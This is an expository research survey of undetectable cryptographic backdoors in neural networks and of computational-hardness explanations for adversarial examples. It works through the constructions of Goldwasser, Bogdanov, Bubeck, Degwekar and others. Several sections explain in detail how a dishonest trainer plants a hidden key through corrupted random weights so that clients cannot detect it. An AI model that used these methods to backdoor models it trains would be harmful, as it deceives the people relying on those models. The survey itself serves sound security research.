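All this supports the first of the four claimed differences, that backdoored adversarial examples exist even when honest training is robust. The claim is a theorem for the signature construction, and the majority vote is an instance of it. The claim is less clear for the cosine networks, because their honestly trained versions may not be robust. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that learning with random features is not immune to natural adversarial examples, though they cite theoretical and experimental evidence that it may be more robust than standard training.

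### Random features: beating the key without having it

The second difference is that making backdoored examples requires a key, while anyone can potentially find natural ones. In the signature construction, inputs that trigger the backdoor do require the key, but if the original network is fragile, an attacker can find its natural adversarial examples instead. The formal definition of non-replicability allows this, because it doesn't require that outsiders be unable to find any adversarial examples.

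The claim fails for the cosine networks. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor by its *strength*, which compares the best any efficient attacker can do without the key to what the key holder can do. They put the strength of the cosine backdoor below 1, so the key gives no advantage, and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They don't describe the attack, but two elementary calculations that are not from their paper show why such attacks are possible.

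The first applies to narrow networks. Suppose the input has $d=784$ coordinates, like an MNIST digit, and the network has $m=196$ cosine features. The attacker reads the vectors $g_i$ from the first layer and solves

$$\langle g_i,\delta\rangle=\tfrac12\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

These are 196 linear equations in 784 unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions, and standard linear algebra gives the shortest. Adding $\delta$ to any input shifts every cosine by exactly half a turn. All the features change sign, and so does the answer, just as if the attacker had the key. If $G$ is the matrix with rows $g_i$, the shortest solution is $\delta=\tfrac12G^\top(GG^\top)^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. For Gaussian $g_i$ its length is about

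$$\|\delta\|_2\approx\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{m}{d-m-1}}=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{196}{587}}\approx0.29 .$$

A key spread over all 784 coordinates has length at least $2\sqrt{784}=56$, and the sparse key with $c=2$, which occupies 28 coordinates, has length 10.6. The attacker's vector is far shorter than either, but it changes all 784 coordinates, by about 0.01 each. The sparse key changes only 28, by about 2 each, so the key holder still does better when measured by the number of coordinates changed.

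This calculation lies outside the theorem, which assumes that $m$ is at least $d$. In a wide network there are more equations than unknowns, and the attacker can't solve them all. But she only has to reverse the sign of the weighted sum, and for that a random push is enough. Suppose she adds a random Gaussian vector of length about $r$. The inner product of this vector with each $g_i$ is roughly a Gaussian number $Z$ with standard deviation $r$, and averaging over it gives

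$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(\theta+2\pi Z)\big]=e^{-2\pi^2r^2}\cos\theta .$$

For $r=1$ the factor is about $3\times10^{-9}$, so each cosine's new value is almost unrelated to its old one. The proof of the theorem scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the original sum at most $\sqrt m$. Even with a million features, the original sum therefore contributes less than $10^{-5}$ to the average of the new sum. The new sum is typically about 0.7 in size and about as likely to be positive as negative, so the answer changes about half the time, and an attacker whose first push fails can try another random one.

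The push can also be confined to any 28 coordinates. At length 1, it then has nearly the same effect and changes each coordinate by about 0.2, a tenth of what the key with $c=2$ needs on the same number of coordinates. The attacker doesn't have to know which coordinates the key occupies or read the weights, because she can tell from the network's outputs when a push has worked.

The attack works equally well on the honest network, as the transfer rule requires. An honest cosine network therefore already has an adversarial example near practically every input, at the distance the key uses, and anyone can find it. The white-box theorem for these networks provides two classifiers that are both non-robust at that distance, rather than one that is robust and one that is not. The backdoored classifier also has a single hidden vector that reliably reverses its output on every input. This gives the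 key holder reliability and convenience, but not a smaller perturbation than anyone else needs.

### Honest random numbers

The third difference is that the supplier can still plant a backdoor when training is verified, by corrupting the random numbers used in training. The client can prevent this by supplying the numbers or checking how they were drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having a group of servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers jointly.

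Any of these remedies would remove the backdoor, because a proper random draw almost never contains a key. But they would not remove natural adversarial examples. If a researcher trains a network on her own computer with random numbers that nobody has tampered with, gradient attacks can still break it. This counts against the cryptographic explanation, because the backdoor depends on a corrupted draw.

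### How near the theorems come to ordinary training

The argument so far assumes that an ordinary network has a counterpart of the relevant kind. The signature theorem covers deep networks trained by gradient descent, but the backdoor is hidden only from testers who are limited to querying the model. The white-box theorems are more informative about the network itself, but they apply to a much narrower range of models.

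The cosine and ReLU theorems apply to networks with a single hidden layer, and their proofs require that layer's random weights to stay frozen during training. The proofs replace honest Gaussian vectors with vectors from a hard problem, which works because the honest distribution has a known formula. Once gradient descent has adjusted the weights to the data, nobody has a formula for the weights' distribution or a hard problem whose samples are known to resemble those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe their construction as a proof of concept.

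The obfuscation theorem applies to any training method, but only if the honest trainer obfuscates her network too. She converts the trained classifier into a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates), obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network. The backdoored network is indistinguishable from this obfuscated network, but not from the classifier she trained. The adversarial examples in question occur in ordinarily trained networks, which are not obfuscated.

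*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a white-box result for deep image classifiers that are already trained. But the clean network in its comparison is a copy of the trained one with random noise added to its weights, because trained weights have no standard distribution to compare with.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They argue that every trained network contains directions in its internal activations that an attacker can use as a backdoor, so she only has to find one rather than plant it. They reason that a network that separates two classes must somewhere represent a direction leading from one to the other. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a model backdoored this way is computationally indistinguishable from a clean one.

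If they are right about the directions, backdoors and natural adversarial examples may well have a common source in what the network learned in order to tell the classes apart. An attacker who used one of these directions as a backdoor would be exploiting a weakness that training had already created. The natural vulnerability would then explain why the backdoor works, and the cryptography would explain at most why nobody can tell that someone is using it.

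## Honest networks that contain weaknesses nobody can find

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues posted a way to plant a backdoor in one class of deep networks. The backdoor leaves the distribution over trained networks almost unchanged, so even a tester with unlimited time can hardly detect it. An honest network of this class therefore almost certainly has the same weakness as a backdoored one, and under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can find that weakness. This result is the best support so far for the view that we can learn something from cryptography about networks nobody tampered with.

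### A first layer that compresses its input

The networks have the form

$$F(x)=g(Ax).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$, such as the brightness values of an image. $A$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The trainer draws it at random and never changes it. The rest of the network, $g$, may come from any training method, as long as it ends up *bi-Lipschitz*. This means that there are constants $0<\alpha\leq\beta$ such that, for all $u$ and $v$,

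$$\alpha\|u-v\|\leq\|g(u)-g(v)\|\leq\beta\|u-v\| .$$

The upper bound prevents $g$ from moving nearby points far apart, and the lower bound prevents it from moving distant points close together. So if $F$ gives almost the same output for two different inputs, $A$ must already have mapped them to nearby points.

The network outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The distance between two embeddings should reflect how similar their inputs are. The weakness is that some pairs of different inputs have abnormally close embeddings.

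To plant such pairs, the dishonest trainer picks a key $z$ of $n$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. She draws each row $a_i$ of $A$ as a Gaussian vector and removes nearly all of its component along $z$, so that $|\langle a_i,z\rangle|\leq\kappa\sqrt n$ for some tiny $\kappa$. For an honest row, this inner product is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size. She does the rest of the training honestly. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$ and $Az$ is almost zero, adding $z$ to any input moves the output by at most $\beta\kappa\sqrt{mn}$.

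### Why every property carries over

Computational indistinguishability only transfers properties that an efficient algorithm can check. Now suppose that the total variation distance between the honest networks $F$ and the backdoored networks $\hat F$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Then for every property $E$,

$$\big|\Pr[\hat F\text{ has }E]-\Pr[F\text{ has }E]\big|\leq\varepsilon ,$$

because this distance limits even a test that tries all $2^n$ sign vectors. Let $E$ be the property that some sign vector $z$ satisfies $|\langle a_i,z\rangle|\leq\kappa\sqrt n$ for every row. A backdoored network always has this property, so an honest one has it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It doesn't matter that nobody can check $E$ efficiently.

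This $\varepsilon$ is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it shrinks like $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, when $m$ also grows. It can't shrink faster, because a simple test achieves that advantage. The test adds up the squares of the entries of $A$, which total about $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $m$ less for a planted one, whose rows have lost their component along $z$. For a matrix with 28 rows and 784 columns, the total is about 21,952 with a standard deviation of 210, so a drop of 28 gives an advantage of only about 5%. An advantage that large would be unacceptable in an encryption scheme, but the inference holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is well below 1.

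### Counting the hidden vectors

One can also see that honest matrices have the weakness without mentioning backdoors. Fix a sign vector $z$. Its inner product with an honest row is a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sqrt n$, which lies within $\kappa\sqrt n$ of zero with probability about $\kappa\sqrt{2/\pi}$ when $\kappa$ is small. The $m$ rows are independent and there are $2^n$ sign vectors, so the expected number of suitable ones is

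$$\mathbb E[N]\approx 2^n\Big(\kappa\sqrt{2/\pi}\Big)^m .$$

The expected number falls to 1 when $\kappa\approx\sqrt{\pi/2}\cdot2^{-n/m}$. For a 28-by-28 image ($n=784$) and $m=28$, that is about $5\times10^{-9}$. At $\kappa=10^{-8}$, it is already nearly two billion. Applying the signs in any one of these vectors to the 784 numbers in each row makes all 28 row sums smaller than $3\times10^{-7}$, whereas random signs give sums of around 28.

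When $m$ and $n/m$ are both large, nearly all honest matrices have close to the average number of suitable vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues show this by proving that $\mathbb E[N^2]$ is barely larger than $\mathbb E[N]^2$, which rules out the possibility that a few matrices have enormous numbers of suitable vectors while most have none.

The same calculation proves that the planting is hard to detect. The dishonest trainer chooses $z$ first and then a matrix to fit it, so a matrix with twice as many suitable sign vectors is twice as likely to come up. In terms of probability densities,

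$$\rho_{\text{planted}}(A)=\rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]} .$$

If $N(A)$ is nearly the same for almost all matrices, the last factor is close to 1 and the two distributions nearly coincide. But if a third of honest matrices had no suitable vector, the dishonest trainer would never produce them, and a tester with enough time could use this to distinguish the two distributions with an advantage of at least a third.

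The weakness in honest networks therefore explains why the backdoor is hard to detect. An honest matrix already has the weakness because it squeezes $2^{784}$ sign vectors into 28 dimensions, and the backdoor only gives the trainer knowledge of one vector that exploits it. Other researchers had studied the threshold at which such vectors exist in a problem called the symmetric binary perceptron, without considering backdoors. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, date the first results on this threshold to 2019.

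### Why an efficient search should fail

A natural way to look for a suitable vector is to go through the columns of $A$ one at a time, choosing each sign to keep the running total as short as possible. Refined versions reach a $\kappa$ of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, about 0.19 for the 28-by-784 matrix, but suitable vectors exist down to a $\kappa$ about forty million times smaller.

The inputs must be restricted to whole numbers, because if they could be any real numbers, an attacker could use linear algebra to find a vector that $A$ sends exactly to zero, and scale it to any size. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) shows how well this attack works when the attacker rounds the vector to whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$. The output is still shorter than a typical one by a factor of roughly $B$, but the best vectors in that range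 give an exponentially larger reduction.

The evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better comes from lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show how to turn a fast solver for this problem into a method for finding short vectors in any lattice with $m$ dimensions. The method starts with $n$ random Gaussian vectors, spread so widely that their positions within the cells of the lattice are practically uniform. The coordinates of those positions form a random matrix, and the solver finds signs that make its columns nearly cancel. Summing the original Gaussian vectors with the same signs and making a small correction gives a lattice vector shorter than those in the starting basis. Repeating the procedure gives shorter and shorter vectors.

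The proof therefore assumes that, for every polynomial approximation factor, at least one of three lattice problems takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. The problems are finding a full set of short independent vectors, estimating how far a point can lie from the lattice, and finding a lattice point near a given target. In their abstract, Bogdanov and colleagues state the assumption as the hardness of learning with errors, the discrete counterpart of the problem used to hide the cosine backdoor.

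The proof covers only part of the gap. It rules out efficient algorithms only when $\kappa$ is below about $1/\sqrt n$ and $n$ is larger than $m$ by a polynomial factor. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether the problem is hard when $n$ is a fixed multiple of $m$. Bogdanov and colleagues give less direct evidence for that case in the 2025 paper, where they prove that the solutions are arranged in a way that blocks many algorithms whose output changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly.

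The 28-by-784 example shows how many suitable vectors exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are hard to find. With $m=28$, its proof relies on lattice problems in 28 dimensions, which are easy to solve.

### The clothing images and the four searches

Bogdanov and colleagues trained one such network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, to show that these networks can learn something useful. The network's frozen first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns. A linear classifier using the network's embeddings was about 89% accurate, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%.

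Adding $z$ itself would change each pixel by only one brightness step and push black or white pixels out of range. They therefore scaled $z$ up and made the images greyer to leave room for the larger change, which reduced the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the network places an ankle boot much closer to its backdoored version than to another ankle boot.

The demonstration is weak evidence about honest networks of the same size. Bogdanov and colleagues did not compute the total variation distance for these dimensions. Since $\sqrt{256/784}$ is about 0.57, the theorem gives no useful bound on it, and by the same estimate as before, the sum-of-squares test alone has an advantage of about 16%. A more serious problem is that $n/m$ is only about 3, so by the counting formula, suitable sign vectors exist only down to a $\kappa$ of about 0.15. If the trainer plants one with a much smaller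 $\kappa$, an honest matrix of this size will almost certainly contain nothing comparable.

Honest matrices of this size should still contain other hidden pairs, which the backdoor does not use. Their differences use the full range of brightness values instead of only $+1$ and $-1$. By the threshold in the 2025 paper, $A$ should shrink some of these differences to around $10^{-8}$ of their expected length, while known efficient algorithms find differences that shrink only to about 0.002.

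Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to find planted vectors with four algorithms, using a single layer without the rest of the network. Three of them ran on matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows:

- One simply takes the shortest column of $A$.
- Another chooses the entries column by column, and they kept the best of 100 runs.
- The third rounds a random vector that $A$ sends to zero, again with the best of 100 runs.

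For the planted vector, $\|Az\|$ was between $1.6\times10^{-10}$ and $3.3\times10^{-10}$. The column-by-column method, the best of the three, reached values from 0.03 to 0.13, which are hundreds of millions of times larger.

The fourth was LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, which Bogdanov and colleagues ran with up to 50 columns. It recovers the planted vector if $\kappa$ is small enough, so the trainer can't make the backdoor arbitrarily strong. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL beyond 50 columns. This protection is weaker than a hardness proof because LLL can also run in exact arithmetic.

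These trials show that a planted vector can be hard to find, but they don't show that honest matrices contain one. In an honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns, the expected number of sign vectors with $\kappa=10^{-9}$ is below $10^{-60}$. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the honest and planted matrices are no longer statistically close when $\kappa$ is this small, but they think it plausible that no efficient test can tell them apart. If they are right, this matches the earlier case, in which the backdoored network has a weakness that the honest one lacks.

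### The reverse of the familiar adversarial example

Bogdanov and colleagues call their pairs *invariance-based* adversarial examples. The input changes a lot but the output hardly moves, unlike in a natural adversarial example. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based example as a bounded change that alters the input's true label but not the classifier's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant classifier still labels it a 3.

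The planted pairs don't meet this stricter definition, because the true label doesn't have to change. A boot with every pixel one brightness step lighter or darker is still a boot, and a network that gives it almost the same embedding is behaving correctly. The only abnormal thing is how closely the embeddings match. After the scaling in the clothing demonstration, the image has visible noise but still shows a boot.

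Pairs with different true labels are easy to find in these networks without a key, as a short calculation shows (it is not from the paper). Let $x$ be an image of a boot and $y$ an image of a shirt, and set

$$x'=y-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A(y-x).$$

Then $Ax'=Ax$, so the network gives $x'$ exactly the embedding of the boot. But $x'$ differs from the shirt by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the distance between the two images, which is 19% for the 28-by-784 matrix. If the images differ by about 80 brightness steps per pixel, $x'$ is the shirt with noise of about 15 steps per pixel. Rounding $x'$ to whole steps spoils the exact match, but $Ax'$ is still almost 300 times closer to $Ax$ than $Ay$ is. (With 256 rows the noise is much heavier, at 57% of the distance.)

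This $x'$ is an invariance-based example when compared with the boot, and nearly an ordinary adversarial example when compared with the shirt. An attacker can therefore use linear algebra to make the network mistake a shirt for a boot. The pairs that cryptography hides have embeddings that match far more closely than this attack requires.

Ordinarily trained networks also have invariance-based examples that people can find without a key. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues report that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep its answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier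 was then shown digits with changes within that limit that were meant to turn them into other digits. It agreed with people on 60% of the images made by an automated attack and 12% of those made by hand.

Robust training also affects the two kinds differently. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers are. An explanation of why a network ignores changes that matter therefore can't simply be reused to explain why it reacts to changes that don't matter.

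### How natural are these networks?

Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that "natural DNN instances inherently possess cryptographic properties" (a DNN is a deep neural network). They have a good case for the random layer itself. It is surprising that this layer can hide anything from an efficient search, because it uses a common tool that nobody designed for secrecy. Random Gaussian matrices are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, a use dating to a 1984 lemma of Johnson and Lindenstrauss. Most cryptographic systems, by contrast, depend on rigid algebraic structures, and a small change can make them insecure.

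The claim is much weaker for the networks in which people find natural adversarial examples, because their first layer is usually trained. The close pairs still exist after training, since any matrix that compresses enough must map some different whole-number inputs to nearly the same point. But the proof that these pairs are hard to find requires a random matrix, and nobody has extended it to trained weights.

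The bi-Lipschitz condition also excludes ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten classes must reduce a longer list of numbers to ten, and a linear layer that does this maps some different inputs to the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding and trained the classifier separately.

Even within the permitted class, depth weakens the guarantee. The usual leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, and each layer that uses it can reduce the guaranteed strength of the backdoor by a factor of 100. If we ignore the unspecified constants in the theorem's formula, it starts at about two million for the 28-by-784 matrix, and three such layers can reduce that to about two.

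Gradient attacks find natural adversarial examples, so the hidden pairs can't be those examples, even in a network that meets every condition of the theorem.

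## The view that robust classifiers exist but are too hard to learn

Four years before the backdoor paper, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) used computational hardness to explain adversarial examples in honestly trained classifiers. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, they suggested that a robust classifier may exist, and that the data may be enough to identify it, but that no efficient algorithm can find it. An honest trainer would then end up with a fragile classifier because she can't compute a robust one.

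### Four possibilities

Bubeck and colleagues list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known training method might produce vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data would identify it, but the computation is infeasible.
4. A feasible algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

They cite human vision as evidence against the first possibility, since people classify images with few errors and are rarely fooled by small perturbations. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), one could expect a robust classifier to exist if most images of each class lie in small regions and the regions of different classes are well separated.

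They have a theorem against the second possibility. Suppose the trainer has a finite list of candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust. If an attacker can fool a candidate on at least 10% of inputs, that candidate withstands attack on all of $n$ random examples with probability at most $0.9^n$. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and 7,000 examples, the expected number of such candidates that pass this test is at most $2^{1000}\cdot0.9^{7000}\approx5\times10^{-20}$. The number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But testing $2^{1000}$ candidates one at a time is impossible, so the third possibility remains open.

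The theorem also extends to data that resemble the output of a neural network of a fixed design. The number of examples needed then grows with the number of weights times the number of layers. For a million weights and ten layers, the bound is over a hundred million, ignoring its unspecified constants. The theorem shows that the number of examples needed is not exponential, but not that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough.

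### A task whose solution lies in secret directions

To show that the third possibility can occur, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task and proved it hard for *statistical-query* algorithms. Such an algorithm never sees individual examples. It chooses a function $\psi$ of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the average of $\psi$ over the data with some error:

$$\mathbb E\big[\psi(X,f(X))\big]+\xi,\qquad |\xi|\leq\tau .$$

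Here $f(X)$ is the correct label and $\tau$ is the precision. For example, $\psi$ could be 1 if a certain pixel is bright and the label is "cat", and 0 otherwise. Most known learning algorithms fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Answering $T$ queries takes roughly $T/\tau^2$ examples, so 100 queries at a precision of 0.01 take about a million.

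The task has two classes of inputs with $d$ coordinates. Bubeck and colleagues pick $k$ secret directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ at right angles to each other. In all other directions, both classes follow a standard Gaussian distribution with density $G$. In the secret directions, one class follows a density $A$ and the other a density $B$. Write $t_i=\langle u_i,x\rangle$ for the position of $x$ along the $i$-th secret direction, and $\varphi(x)$ for the standard Gaussian density in all $d$ dimensions. The first class then has the density

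$$p_A(x)=\varphi(x)\,\prod_{i\leq k}\frac{A(t_i)}{G(t_i)} .$$

It is a plain Gaussian, corrected only along the secret directions. The second class has $B$ in place of $A$.

$A$ and $B$ have narrow peaks in different places, but they agree with the Gaussian on many moments (the averages of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on). In the simplest version, $A$ puts half its weight at $-1$ and half at $1$, while $B$ puts two thirds at 0 and a sixth at each of $\pm\sqrt3$. Like the Gaussian, both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0. They first differ from each other in the fourth moment. With more peaks, more moments agree. The construction also blurs the peaks slightly.

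Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell which set of peaks an input is near, even after a small perturbation. A learner who doesn't know them gets almost the same answer for both classes from nearly every query, because each query is informative for only a tiny fraction of the possible choices of directions. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. The Gaussian pancakes in the cosine backdoor hide a direction in much the same way.

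The task so far is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that is 0 in one class and a small number $\rho$ in the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to classify every input correctly. But an attacker who may move the input by more than $\rho$ can erase the difference, so a learner that needs robustness still faces the original problem. A robust classifier ignores the extra coordinate, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough to identify one.

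The robust classifier tolerates only perturbations of length about $(\log d)^{0.49}$, while the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$. For $d=3{,}072$, ignoring constants, these lengths are 2.8 and 55. The proof does not cover methods that use individual training examples, such as copying the label of the nearest one, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too.

### Pseudorandom strings instead of Gaussians

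Six months later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, gave a simpler construction that covers every efficient learner. They start with a case missing from the list of four, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. The task is again based on a generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256, and a classifier must tell its outputs from random strings. A classifier could label a string "output" if it differs from some output in at most 10 bits. It would be right on every output even after an attacker flips 10 bits. Outputs are so rare that the attacker could fool it on fewer than one in a billion random strings. But no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing, even without an attacker.

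They then use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes, and outputs one bit of each result. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can recognise the outputs, but doing so without them is infeasible under the standard assumption that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo $N$. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the answer makes ordinary learning easy.

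Bubeck and colleagues concluded that this task has an efficient classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, 2019) found a gap in this claim. The trapdoor recognises an exact output, but not a string that is only close to one. The only known remedy is to try every way of undoing the changes, which for 5 flipped bits out of 1,000 means checking about 8 trillion strings.

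They repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some of its bits have changed. They also used a pseudorandom function $F_k$, whose values look random to anyone without the key $k$. For a random string $x$, the two classes consist of

$$\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,F_k(x))\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

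The first bit reveals the answer. Someone who knows $k$ can ignore that bit, decode the rest and check it against $F_k(x)$, even if an attacker has flipped an eighth of the bits. Once the attacker sets the first bit to 0, a learner without $k$ can only guess. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, the same minimal assumption as the signature backdoor.

In this task the perturbation only removes a hint, and the rest was unlearnable anyway. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task where the perturbation itself causes the difficulty. One class is the codewords of a random linear code, and the other is the same codewords with every bit flipped. On clean examples, a learner can use linear algebra to work out the code and even generate new examples of both classes. But if an attacker flips a few bits at random, classifying the strings amounts to a problem called learning parity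 with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard. Whoever set up the code can keep a trapdoor that lets them classify the noisy strings efficiently. This task is a better model of a fragile classifier because nobody has added a coordinate that reveals the class.

### Hard robust learning would yield cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. They assume that a task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs, whatever the attacker does within the allowed distance. They also assume that under one fixed, efficient attack, no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time. The robust classifier still separates the two distributions that this attack produces from the two classes, so their total variation distance is at least 0.8. Yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart well. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions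 yields a one-way function, provided that a program can sample from them, and one-way functions are enough for encryption with a shared secret key.

So either robust learning is feasible or cryptographers gain a new construction. Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if image classification yielded cryptography. They therefore offer the fourth possibility as an optimistic reading, in which natural tasks that have a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn it that nobody has found yet.

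The theorem supports this optimism less than it may seem to, because it assumes a single attack that works against every efficiently learned classifier. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient of one particular network. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, for example, resisted most perturbations made for an ordinarily trained copy. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to obtain one-way functions if the attacker may tailor her perturbations to the classifier. Robust learning on images could therefore be infeasible without yielding any cryptography.

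### Every learner on some tasks, or one dishonest learner on any task

A signature backdoor works for any task, but it requires a dishonest trainer. The hardness results apply even when the trainer is honest, because they show that no efficient learner can find a robust classifier for a few specially constructed tasks. They could therefore explain natural adversarial examples if natural tasks resemble those.

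If an ordinary classifier on one of the constructed tasks relies on the coordinate that reveals the correct label, every input has an adversarial example. The attacker needs no secret to find it, and the change affects only that coordinate and also fools any other classifier that relies on it. This fits the first four of the five facts much better than a backdoor does. It does not fit the fifth, because adversarial training helps a great deal on CIFAR-10 but could not help at all on the constructed tasks, where no efficient learner does better than chance under attack.

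### Hardness for the attacker

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. It starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples and changes the task so that every input comes with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the new classifier answers as before. Otherwise, it reports tampering instead of giving a label.

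An attacker can find a nearby input that the original classifier gets wrong, but she also has to sign it, which she can't do efficiently. With unlimited time she could find a valid signature by exhaustive search, and since signatures are short, the forged input would still be close to the original. Each input also carries its own verification key, protected by an error-correcting code so that the attacker can't replace the key by changing the input slightly. A second construction, for classifiers that must always give a label, has almost no errors under efficient attacks, but an attacker with unlimited time can make it wrong about half the time.

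Signatures thus play the opposite role from the one in a backdoor, where a valid signature triggers the error. The result doesn't explain natural adversarial examples, because gradient attacks find those easily and photographs don't come with signatures. Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is ad hoc. They reply that the number of possible perturbations grows exponentially with the dimension, so finding an adversarial one might be hard in more natural tasks too. They leave open whether this is true for images.

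### Do images show this kind of hardness?

The main objection to the hardness explanation is that its evidence comes from tasks designed to be hard. Bubeck and colleagues call a similar result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) still cites computational separations only for the constructed tasks described above.

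Progress on CIFAR-10 also counts against a strong version of the thesis. In 2019, the best defence still classified fewer than half of attacked images correctly, and *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported no significant change since 2018. RobustBench's best model now classifies nearly three quarters of them correctly, and training it was computationally feasible. Hardness therefore can't explain why ordinarily trained networks score zero under attack. At most, it could explain why nobody has done much better than RobustBench's best model.

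Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied that remaining gap in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images each, and fitted curves that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of the data. Their best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images with over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, reached 74%. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

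In a small test, people scored only about 90% on images made to fool the best model, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. So part of the gap comes from the benchmark, and the real shortfall is closer to 16 percentage points than 26.

The partial success of adversarial training doesn't show that the remaining robustness can feasibly be learned. One could construct a task in which most inputs carry a robust cue that is easy to learn and the others carry only a pseudorandom one. Adversarial training would make progress on it and then stall. Human vision shows that a fast and fairly robust classifier exists, but this doesn't settle whether one can feasibly be learned. The key holder also has such a classifier in the constructed tasks, where it is too hard to learn from examples, and people don't learn to see from labelled photographs alone.

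But the scaling curves are not evidence of hardness in the cryptographic sense either. They are extrapolated from one type of network and one training method, so a better algorithm could do better than they predict. They also cover only one image size, while the theorems describe how the required computation grows with the dimension.

Lange and colleagues show that robust learning is sometimes not much harder than ordinary learning. They consider inputs from a Gaussian distribution and classifiers for which the probability that an input lies within distance $r$ of the decision boundary is at most $Kr$, for every $r$. The standard method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the answer. The resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best of these robust classifiers, but it can be fragile. Lange and colleagues add constraints that limit how much the polynomial can vary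 near a typical input. Their algorithm achieves nearly the same accuracy, and the probability that an input lies within $r$ of its classifier's boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. If $r$ is small enough, the bound on its running time is almost the same as for ordinary learning. In this setting the fragility was a defect of the standard method, as in the fourth possibility.

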